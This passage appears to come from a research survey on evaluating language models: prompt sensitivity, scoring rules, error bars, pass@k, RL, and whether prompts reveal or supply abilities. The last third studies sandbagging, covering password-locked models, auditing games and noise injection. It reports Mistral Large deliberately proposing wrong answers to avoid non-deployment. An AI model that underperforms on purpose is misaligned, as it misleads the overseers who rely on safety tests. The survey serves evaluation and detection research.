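A scaffold also changes a prompt's layout, and layout alone has had large effects on scores. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. Over 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points.

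Layout also affected comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one layout, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least 2 points with a different layout. These models are obsolete, and the prompts included worked examples, so the figures don't measure how sensitive current models are to layout.

Newer models are still sensitive to some edits that leave the correct answer the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested such edits on six multiple-choice tests. The worst word-level edit, such as a typo or a spacing change, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, set to minimal thinking, by 9.3 points. The worst paraphrase lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. These figures overstate the effect of a typical edit because they take the worst of several, and they include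 some chance variation because each condition was run only once.

In the same study, a single edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though even a swap between two neighbouring models counted as a change. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude more accurate but hardly more robust. The most damaging kinds of edit lowered its score by an average of 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 points without it.

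Scores can vary much less between prompts when models reason before they answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with three prompts. The first asked for the answer, the second cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the third demanded only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, which left little room for improvement. QwQ-32B had more room, but its scores were also nearly identical, at 93.2%, 93.3% and 93.2%. The letter-only prompt restricted the final reply, which came after the models had reasoned.

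The most reliable way to measure a lift is to use the same templates with and without the scaffold and average over several of them. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends averaging over many prompts when developers want to know how robust a model is, and comparing each model's best prompt when they are choosing a model for a particular product. Comparing best prompts requires testing the winning prompts on fresh questions.

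The comparison prompt needs equally careful wording. Ariel and colleagues tried four ways of asking for just the final answer. On GSM8K, switching between them reversed which model gained more in 13% of model pairs under the requested baseline, but in only 1% under the forced baseline.

### Strict and lenient scoring

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates when they counted the option it gave the highest probability as its answer. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when another model judged whether its written answers were correct.

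An AI judge isn't always necessary. On maths problems, rules that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results. Even when averages are stable, correctness on individual questions can change. Human raters checked samples from all six of the study's tests and found that correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of questions. On the hardest science test it was the same for only 52%.

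A scaffold can produce a large false lift if it improves formatting. Ariel and colleagues asked for answers in a box, and their strict scoring gave no credit without one. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 usually gave just a number when asked for the final answer on GSM8K. It scored 11.4% under strict scoring and 40.2% under lenient scoring, which also accepted correct answers in other formats. Its lift from step-by-step reasoning was therefore 85.4 points under strict scoring and 56.8 under lenient scoring. The extra 28.6 points came almost entirely from putting the answer in a box.

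On BIG-Bench Hard, worked examples also mostly taught the format. Five solved questions raised strict scores in the requested baseline by 21.7 points but lenient scores by only 1.4.

The right rule depends on what the score is for. If other software has to read the answer, a missing box is a failure and strict scoring is appropriate. If the question is whether a scaffold revealed a latent ability to solve problems, a correct answer outside the box should count. Reporting both scores helps separate gains in formatting from gains in problem solving. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) likewise separates format compliance from the rest of a prompt's effect, after finding that sensitivity to the instructions around a question ranged from almost none to more than enough to dominate the average score.

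### How much of a lift could be chance?

Suppose an evaluator tests a scaffold on 198 questions, with one answer per question in each condition. The scaffold turns 23 wrong answers into right ones and 17 right answers into wrong ones. The lift is 6 out of 198, or about 3 percentage points, but 40 answers, about 20%, switched between right and wrong.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each question. For answers that are simply right or wrong, this comes to

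SE = √((c − d²) / n)

where c is the share of answers that changed, d is the lift and n is the number of questions. Here it is √((0.20 − 0.03²) / 198), or about 3.2 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to +9 points, so the scaffold could easily have no effect or make things slightly worse.

If the same share of answers changed, an evaluator would need about 850 questions for the interval around an observed 3-point lift to just exclude zero. An 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point lift would require about 1,700.

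Using the same questions in both conditions already reduces the standard error in this calculation. If the evaluator treated the scores as two independent samples, with accuracy around 60%, the standard error would be about 4.9 points.

Asking each question several times also helps, but it averages out only the random variation in the model's replies, not the differences in the scaffold's effect from question to question. Suppose that random variation accounts for 0.16 of the variance of 0.20 in the example. Ten attempts per question in each condition would then reduce the standard error from 3.2 to about 1.7 points, but getting it below 1.4 would require more questions.

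Repeating each question is often worthwhile. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answered the same questions, random variation in their replies was usually larger than the variation between questions. On HumanEval, which has only 164 coding problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if the evaluator uses one attempt per problem and compares only their overall scores. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated attempts reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

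Repeated answers to the same question aren't independent evidence, however. In the example, with 25 attempts per question, an evaluator who treated the 4,950 pairs of answers as separate questions would calculate a standard error of 0.6 points instead of the correct 1.5. Evaluators can make the same mistake when they use several templates or ask several questions about one passage. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing in which typical evaluation software reported standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

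Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes a model always pick its most likely next token, which removes most of the variation between attempts. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. A question the model would get right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, while one it would get right 40% of the time may become one it always gets wrong. This can change the average score, and it turns random variation into differences between questions, which repeated attempts can't remove. Ariel and colleagues used the most likely token throughout, but when they reran five models with random sampling, the average lifts changed by less than a point.

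Testing many models or scaffolds makes a lucky result more likely. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correcting for the 36 possible comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how to make that correction while taking into account that all the models answered the same questions.

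The law school test is an example of such a result. On an official exam with 77 questions, Ku found that one small model scored 53.2% with the plain prompt, 59.7% with the expert prompt and 70.1% when told to give only a letter. The p-value was 0.010, but Ku had tested eight models, and eight independent tests have about a 34% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck. On the larger set of 1,037 questions, the same model scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7% with the same three prompts.

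## How can one tell an ability revealed from an ability supplied?

A gain that holds up under a fair baseline, careful scoring and a significance test may still not show that the ability was in the model's weights, because the prompt may have supplied part of the solution. Evaluators can check this by changing the prompt, the number of attempts, the token budget, the tasks, the weights or the model's internal state. Each of these tests can mislead, so a claim of latent ability needs support from several.

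### Taking the information out of the prompt

The most direct test is to delete the task-specific parts of the added text and see whether the gain remains. Suppose a scheduling prompt says "Convert all times to one time zone, then list the constraints before answering." If "List the constraints before answering" works just as well, the tip about time zones did not cause the gain. If the gain disappears, the tip probably supplied something the model lacked or would not have thought of.

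Evaluators should also try neutral text of the same length, in case any addition changes the score, and several paraphrases, in case one wording did well by chance. But irrelevant text can lower the score, as the prompt about honey and dolphins did in the *GEPA* experiments. Comparing a scaffold with a prompt like that would exaggerate the scaffold's benefit, so it is safer to use several neutral texts and also report the score with nothing added.

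Testing whether a gain persists when the prompt is paraphrased cannot settle whether the ability was latent. A hint that gives away the answer still does so when reworded, so the gain may persist even if the prompt supplied the ability. A gain can also depend on the exact wording of a prompt that supplies no relevant information. In the cue study, "Okay" worked far better than some other openings, although it contained no information about the problems.

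In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) tested models with gradually increasing help. A large model splits a question into steps and solves each one. It then writes versions of the question with the first step already solved, then the first two, and so on up to all but the last. The minimum level of help is the fewest solved steps the tested model needs to get the right answer.

In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The first level of help adds that she uses seven eggs, and the second adds that nine are left. A model that reaches the answer, $18, only at the second level has shown that it can multiply nine by two, but not that it can solve the original problem.

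The results varied widely between the six small models tested. On 61 problems that involved converting units and adding durations, Qwen2.5-7B solved 67% alone and the rest with help. Llama-3.2-3B solved 10% alone and another 31% with help, and failed the other 59% even when every step but the last was done for it.

An and colleagues then took time-calculation questions that three of the models had solved only with help, and replaced the supplied values with placeholders. The models still saw the list of steps, but their accuracy fell from 100% to between 7.6% and 14.4%. An and colleagues present this as evidence that the help supported the models' reasoning rather than leaking information. The result is closer to evidence against latent ability, because the models needed the intermediate answers and not just the plan.

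Even the remaining 7.6 to 14.4% may overstate what the plan contributed. The models had failed all of these questions in their original form, and rewording a question sometimes turns a failure into a success by luck. Testing paraphrases that contained no plan would have shown how often this happens.

There is no exact point at which helping a model becomes giving it the solution, but it is useful to ask what work the model still has to do. "Work out what is left before calculating the income" gives the model a plan for Janet's problem but no numbers, so it still has to do all the arithmetic. "Nine eggs are left" gives it most of the solution.

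### Does the unprompted model ever succeed?

If a model sometimes solves a problem with no help, the weights must already support a solution, and a scaffold may only make it more likely. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Evaluators draw n samples, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer.

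Suppose 3 of 100 samples are correct. Then pass@1 is 3%, but pass@50 is

1 − C(97, 50) / C(100, 50) = 1 − (50 × 49 × 48) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 88%.

A model that looks incapable on one attempt will therefore usually succeed at least once in 50. That success is evidence that the ability is latent, though it may not help someone who can't tell which of the 50 answers is right.

The estimate is rough for a single question. Three successes in 100 are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%, which would put pass@50 between 27% and 99%. Averaging over many questions makes the estimate much more reliable.

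Guessing is a bigger problem. On a four-option question, random guessing has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, and is almost certain to be right at least once in 50. A high pass@50 on a multiple-choice test is therefore not evidence of ability. Guessing can work even in open-ended maths. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guesses would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Programming problems with good tests are much harder to solve by luck.

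Complete failure is not conclusive either, because a model with a true success rate of 1% has about an 8% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make them likelier?

Researchers have used pass@k most in a dispute about reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards correct answers. If RL only makes a base model's existing solutions more likely, the base model has much more latent ability than its ordinary scores suggest, and a good prompt might bring some of it out.

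*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL versions on maths, code and image-based problems. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a set of olympiad-level maths problems, 450 steps of RL raised the share that Qwen2.5-7B solved in one attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

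To check whether guessing explained the result, they removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. They found a similar pattern on the 18 that were left. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. Of the six problems they could judge, the base model had at least one valid solution to five, and the RL model to four. These samples are tiny, but the pattern was also similar in code, where guessing is hardly possible.

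By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every number of attempts. This result helps check the method, because it shows that pass@k can rise when training supplies something new.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the gains of RL from base models without training. If p(x) is the probability that a model gives to a whole answer x, their method aims to sample answers in proportion to p(x)^α, with α = 4, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method generates part of an answer, picks a random earlier point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version, mostly according to the probability the model gives it and without access to the correct answer.

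This "power sampling" differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to either of two answers with a probability of 30% each. With the same α, low-temperature sampling takes the first opening only 16% of the time, because the second is more likely overall (60%). Power sampling takes the first opening 61% of the time, because that opening leads to the most likely complete answer.

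For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the percentages of correct answers on one attempt were as follows:

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

Power sampling nearly matched RL on maths and beat it on code, which is good evidence that much of the RL model's performance was available in the base model. However, about three quarters of the gain on MATH-500 came from lowering the temperature. *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster version of the method, did at least as well as the original on 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that aiming for the power distribution beats low temperature only when the base model already suits the task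 fairly well.

Power sampling also did much worse on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues, who also studied borrowed tokens, tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. It scored 9.6% on AIME 2024 and 13.8% on AIME 2025. The base model scored 16.7% and 13.3% when it always took its most likely token, and the RL model scored about 23% on both. Power sampling also increased the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, so some of its failures may come from the sampler getting stuck rather than from missing knowledge.

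Several replies to Yue and colleagues accept the pass@k pattern but dispute their conclusion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary RL mostly trains a model on problems where its pass@256 cannot improve. The model typically makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one in eight succeeds, the model is already almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so further training can only make its answers more reliable and less varied.

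Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two harder tests. Even after ordinary RL, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. An overall decline can therefore hide new successes. Some of those may be luck, since a problem with a low success rate can easily move from no successes to one.

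Chen and colleagues' improved training method changed pass@256 by only 0.4, 0 and 0.2 points on three of four tests. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it added 10 points, or three problems out of 30. They argue convincingly that a falling pass@256 doesn't prove RL taught the model nothing, but their evidence that it taught the model much is weak.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a larger improvement by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model could barely solve or just failed to solve, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them and then ran RL. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The method raised the limit on what the model could solve, but the teacher supplied some of the reasoning, so the result doesn't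 show that RL alone would have produced it.

Zhang and colleagues found another reason not to equate an RL model's pass@k with what it has learned. With the borrowed tokens, the base model solved 67.5% of the 120 AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.6% without them and 61.4% for the RL model. The improvement over the RL model was statistically significant, while the improvement over the unaided base model fell just short of significance. RL may therefore teach useful choices while also removing variety that would have let the model benefit from them more often.

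In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) offer the most recent defence of the idea that RL mainly makes existing solutions more likely. They followed a model with 1 billion parameters through 13 stages of RL on school maths. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They say this proves the knowledge was already there. The initial pass@256 of 94.5% suggests that it was, although many answers to school maths problems are small whole numbers that a model might guess. But the rise to 96.9% doesn't support their claim, since it means that RL slightly widened the range of problems the model could solve.

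The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) suggests that such conflicts often reflect how well the base model already fits the task. This seems right. On tasks the base model already sometimes solves, most of the one-attempt gain from RL seems to come from making those solutions more likely. These experiments do not establish the stronger claim that RL can never go beyond the base model. They used models with at most 32 billion parameters and often trained them for only a few hundred steps, so they provide little evidence about RL at the frontier.

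### Giving both conditions the same number of tokens

A scaffold that makes a model write three times as much also gives it more chances to notice a mistake. To separate the effect of the scaffold's wording from the effect of the extra computation, an evaluator can give the ordinary prompt the same token budget, for example by taking a majority vote over three attempts. If the scaffold still does better, its wording probably steers the model towards a better approach. In the Olmo experiments, researchers ran a version of this test by cutting all responses off at the same length, and the cue still did better.

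If the advantage disappears, the ability may still be latent. Extra tokens contain no advice, so whatever the model did with them came from its weights. The result would only mean that the model needed room to work rather than that particular sentence.

The token budget should include discarded text. On MATH-500, power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer, although the final answers were similarly long. Karan and Du estimate this multiplier as N × T / 4B, where N is the number of rewrites per block, T is the length of the answer and B is the block size. With their settings (N = 10 and B = 192), an answer of 6,500 tokens would require generating about 85 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. A fair comparison would let the base model use the same number of tokens on ordinary attempts and choose between them. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Talwar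 and colleagues in which choosing the best of several ordinary answers recovered most of power sampling's gains.

Equal limits can also be unfair in the other direction, because a model that reasons before answering gets no credit if it reaches the limit just before giving its answer. Reporting accuracy at several limits shows this effect.

### Trying new tasks and weaker models

An instruction that reveals a general ability should keep working on any task that needs the ability, whereas a prompt that encodes answers, or rules that fit only a few questions, should stop working on new questions. The new tasks should be recent enough that the model can't have seen them in training, because otherwise the prompt may have brought out memorized answers.

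Success on new tasks still doesn't show that a prompt revealed an ability, because correct general information transfers too. A prompt that explains how to calculate compound interest may help with every new question on the topic, even in a model that didn't know the method. Failure can also have a trivial cause, such as the sampling temperature. RL on maths lowered Phi-3.5-mini's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, but lowering the original model's temperature raised its score to 58.5%. The original model could evidently write much better code than it did at its ordinary setting.

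Testing other models is most informative when one of them is too weak to have the ability. Wei and colleagues' step-by-step examples helped only large models, as one would expect if the examples bring out skills that only those models have. If the same text helps strong and weak models about equally, it is more likely to be supplying the ability.

However, a weak model may fail to use a supplied solution. In *STaD*, Llama-3.2-3B failed most of the unit-conversion problems even when nearly all of the work had been done for it. And a cue that works on only one model may still reveal an ability in that model, because different training data can link the same ability to different words.

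### How little fine-tuning gives the same gain?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can't show directly what the original weights could do. But if a very small amount of fine-tuning produces the same gain as the scaffold, most of the ability was probably there already. Researchers can test their methods on password-locked models, which have a hidden ability that the researchers know exists.

The less a model could have learned from its training data, the more likely it is that a gain came from a latent ability. The number of examples is a poor guide to how much it could have learned, since one example is enough for a model to learn a new phone number. Cai and colleagues used only 20 solutions per round, but each contained a teacher's detailed reasoning about a problem at the edge of the model's ability. A gain from 20 examples that show only how to lay out an answer would be better evidence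 that the ability was latent.

The fine-tuning method in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* comes closer to this. It trains the model towards a sharpened version of the base model's own probabilities, without using correct answers. Modest training of this kind raised pass@k, which suggests it made existing reasoning easier to reach.

RL with very small or faulty reward signals has also raised scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that part of this gain comes from learning the answer format rather than from revealing an ability. The software usually rewards only answers in the expected box, so training teaches models to put them there. When the researchers gave credit for a correct answer in any box, the base model's scores rose on all four tests. A fine-tuning test should therefore use lenient scoring or include a control that teaches only the format.

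### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for the parts of a model that perform a task and check whether they work before the prompt helps. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) did this with a simple pattern task. Each example has three arbitrary words in the form ABA or ABB, and the model must complete a new pair by repeating either its first word or its second.

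Earlier work had found that three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, handle such patterns. The first group turns words into abstract variables, the second predicts which variable comes next, and the third retrieves the matching word. Google's Gemma 2-2B used mostly the same heads with one example as with ten, but their effect on the answer was up to eight times as large with ten.

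To test whether these heads already worked without examples, Wessel used activation patching. Wessel recorded the outputs of selected heads while the model processed a prompt with ten examples, then substituted them for the same heads' outputs on a prompt with no examples. Patching 16 of the model's 208 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 8% to 73% for ABB.

Patching randomly chosen heads outside the circuit left accuracy on ABA below 1%, so the effect depended on which heads received the recorded outputs. Patching only the retrieval heads gave 18%, which is evidence that the patch did not simply copy in the answer. In a further control, where the ten examples and the new pair shared no words, patching only the heads that compute the next variable still had 73% of its usual effect on ABA.

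This is good evidence that the model has latent machinery for following the rule before it sees an example. But the patch supplied the information about which rule to follow, because a lone pair of words doesn't show whether to repeat the first or the second. Given the same prompt, the model produced the first word after a patch from ABA examples and the second after a patch from ABB examples.

Many useful prompts may combine the two in this way, but this experiment isn't enough to show that they do. Wessel found similar circuits in two other models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, but the task is little more than copying a word. Nobody knows whether complicated reasoning depends on circuits that are as easy to find and switch on.

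Studies of RL show how much internal evidence depends on what researchers measure. Bangera and Gupta trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning errors from a model's internal state. The classifiers worked about equally well throughout training, which suggests that RL did not improve the model's internal representation of errors. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that 13 internal features had no measurable link to reasoning early in RL but a clear one by the end, and that many existing features grew stronger. These findings are compatible, because a model can acquire something new without getting better at detecting errors. A feature's absence early in training also doesn't prove that no prompt could have activated it.

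### Reading the results together

The table below gives invented results, as percentages of correct answers, for three scaffolds. Each was tested on a different set of problems with open-ended answers that are hard to guess. All three have a lift of 40 points.

| Condition | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Scaffold C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| With scaffold | 60 | 60 | 60 |
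| Neutral text of equal length | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Scaffold without task content | 58 | 23 | 41 |
| Average of five paraphrases | 55 | 59 | 57 |
| Ordinary prompt, pass@50 | 91 | 27 | 68 |
| Ordinary prompt, equal tokens | 28 | 21 | 30 |
| Scaffold on new kinds of task | 54 | 24 | 43 |
| Fine-tuning on answer layout only | 52 | 22 | 35 |

Scaffold A mostly reveals an ability, because it works without any task content and the model could already solve nearly all of the problems at least once in 50 attempts. Scaffold B mostly supplies one, because its gain nearly disappears without the task content and the unprompted model rarely succeeds. The paraphrases don't distinguish the two, because rewording B preserves its information.

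Scaffold C is the difficult case, and probably the most common one in practice. About half of its lift remains when the task content is removed. The model could already solve many of the problems but needed some of the advice, so the ability was partly latent and partly supplied by the prompt.

It is therefore better to treat latency as a matter of degree, measured by how much help the model needs to succeed reliably. An ability that appears after one general sentence is readily accessible. One that needs a page of advice, thousands of attempts or a long training run is much less accessible, and at some point it makes more sense to say that the help supplied it. These measures won't always give the same result. A model might solve a problem only once in 10,000 attempts, yet solve it reliably when a single word is added to the prompt, so a claim that an ability is latent should specify the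 kind and amount of help.

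## When does prompting miss an ability the model has?

A model may have an ability even if every prompt an evaluator tries fails to bring it out. When a prompt raises a score, the evaluator can investigate whether it revealed an ability or supplied one, but failed prompts leave no success to investigate. Missing an ability matters most when a low score is used as evidence that a model is safe. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If their prompts miss an ability, they may release the model with too few safeguards.

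Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, call an ability hidden if some prompt would bring it out without supplying it, but the evaluator doesn't know which one. An untried prompt might still work, however many others have failed. The prompts people think of also tend to be alike, so a hundred failures are much weaker evidence that the ability is absent than a hundred independent failures would be.

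### Locking an ability behind a password

To find out how often a method misses an ability, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning capable ones to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to get good answers from these password-locked models without the password.

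The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which could easily pass for a prompt scaffold. Most of the prompts used to train weak answers contained a wrong password, such as "Be careful when reading these questions." An evaluator could try that sentence, see no gain, and wrongly conclude that the model could not perform any better.

The experiment tests prompting only weakly, though. Greenblatt and colleagues report that worked examples in the prompt were sometimes not enough on the multiple-choice test MMLU, but they did not compare prompts systematically. They also made no special effort to make the locks resist clever prompts, and they warn that this makes their models a poor fit for such a comparison.

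Fine-tuning repeatedly on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as code and maths. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. Training on one subject also unlocked performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

Some of this success may come from weak locks. On two of the four tasks, even training on the weak model's answers raised the score slightly. But good demonstrations raised it much more, so weak locks can't explain most of the recovery.

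### Where fine-tuning falls short

The demonstrations have to be good. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below what they could do with the password, however many answers were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The need for good demonstrations is a serious problem for any ability that exceeds what people or other models can demonstrate.

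Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise good answers, but the model has to produce some first. In one version, researchers had the model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated the cycle. This recovered most of the hidden performance in code. It did much worse in maths, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there were hardly any correct solutions to reward.

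Even good demonstrations can fail to bring out an ability that has been locked more strongly. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on tougher "circuit-broken" models, whose training also disrupts their internal states when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and steering the model's internal state failed.

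Le and colleagues returned to that last result with eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how much of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores each method closed. Fine-tuning closed 90 to 103% of it. Their own method, which edits the internal state and leaves the weights alone, closed 94 to 101%. If h is the internal state and v is the direction that separates good performance from deliberate failure, the edit is

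h_new = h − (h · v)v + t v

where t is the state's usual position along v when the model is unlocked. In one model they examined closely, the score stayed low until the state had moved about 61% of the way to t, and then jumped. Steering that only nudges the state can therefore stop short of the point where it would work.

On circuit-broken models, the edit failed completely and fine-tuning closed at most 19% of the gap. With the password, these models still scored within 4 points of the original accuracy, so the ability was almost fully intact, but an evaluator using the best methods would have found very little of it.

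### Catching a model that underperforms

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It is harder to notice than a refusal, which also lowers a score but does so openly. The UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well evaluators could catch it in a blind exercise (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password, and a blue team tried to identify those two.

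One of them, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on most tests. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. Its password was a prompt whose tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. Improving the wording of an instruction would probably not uncover that password.

The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses. Many prompts helped the harmless models as much as the sandbagging ones. Cedar, which was imitating a small model, gained less from prompting than that model did. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one of the five models correctly, and Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed.

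In a second phase, the team could also fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test brought out Cedar's hidden performance on that test, and later analysis found the same for Oak. But the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to try this training on Oak's hacking challenges. Some harmless models also improved, one by 10 points on PhD-level science questions.

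These gains also overstate the hidden ability. Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 points after training but by only 13 with the password, which means much of the gain was not hidden ability in the red team's sense. In noughts and crosses, a model could win by copying the demonstration, because the opponent always responded the same way. The team also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which would inflate the gains.

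Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on demonstrations to remove possible sandbagging, rather than to detect it. This makes sense for safety tests, where overestimating a dangerous ability is usually less harmful than underestimating it. The training has to cover the right task, though, since demonstrations from other tests raised Cedar's hacking score but not Oak's.

### Adding noise to the weights

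A stranger way to find a hidden ability is to damage the model slightly. Small random changes to the weights may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before they disrupt the ability itself. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added noise of increasing strength, repeated the process with five random draws, and calculated

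φ = m / b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score at any noise level. An ordinary model should get worse with noise, so its ratio should stay close to 1.

When a prompt told models to answer badly, the ratio ranged from 1.18 to 10.29 across models and tests, but it never exceeded 1.14 with ordinary prompts. For two password-locked models, the ratios were 3.1 and 5.0 without the password and about 1 with it.

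Tice and colleagues also tested a case in which nobody told the model to fail. They asked Mistral Large to do its best, but also showed it a developer's note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. It got 66.6% of 30 school maths problems right, and some of its written reasoning proposed wrong answers so that it would be deployed. Two versions of the model with added noise got all 30 right and didn't mention the note. This is the most natural example in the study, although anyone reading the original model's reasoning would have spotted the problem without adding noise.

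Later tests were much less encouraging. On the eleven password-locked models in Le and colleagues' study, noise closed only 0 to 3% of the gap. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where their models underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where they didn't, a difference too small to identify a sandbagging model reliably.

The ratio can make a modest recovery look large. If a model scores 4% when locked and 84% when unlocked, a rise to 20% gives a ratio of 5 but closes only a fifth of the gap. Taking the best of several hundred noisy versions also favours lucky results, though the low ratios for ordinary models show that luck can't explain the biggest gains. A rise under noise is still a good reason to investigate further. On harder tasks, though, the ability may be more fragile than whatever suppresses it. Noise would then destroy the ability first, so finding no rise is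 very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Do locked abilities resemble natural ones?

Password-locked models are probably easier to unlock than many natural cases. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models learned a simple rule, whereas a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. The researchers had also usually trained the strong model on the task shortly before locking it, so the good answers may have been unusually easy to bring back. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning.

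Real sandbagging could in one respect be easier to catch than a password-locked model's failures. The password-locked model has already learned when to fail, but another model might have to work this out during the test, as Mistral Large did, and leave evidence in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues caution that such a model might also adapt to attempts to catch it.

Artificially hidden abilities do not closely resemble each other. Le and colleagues found an internal direction that unlocked a model told to fail by its prompt, but the same direction recovered about 0% of the gap in a password-locked model. They also used reinforcement learning to train models to fail whenever the context suggested a test. Their edit worked on these models when the answer was a single letter, but it failed in three of four usable runs on a version trained to write free text.

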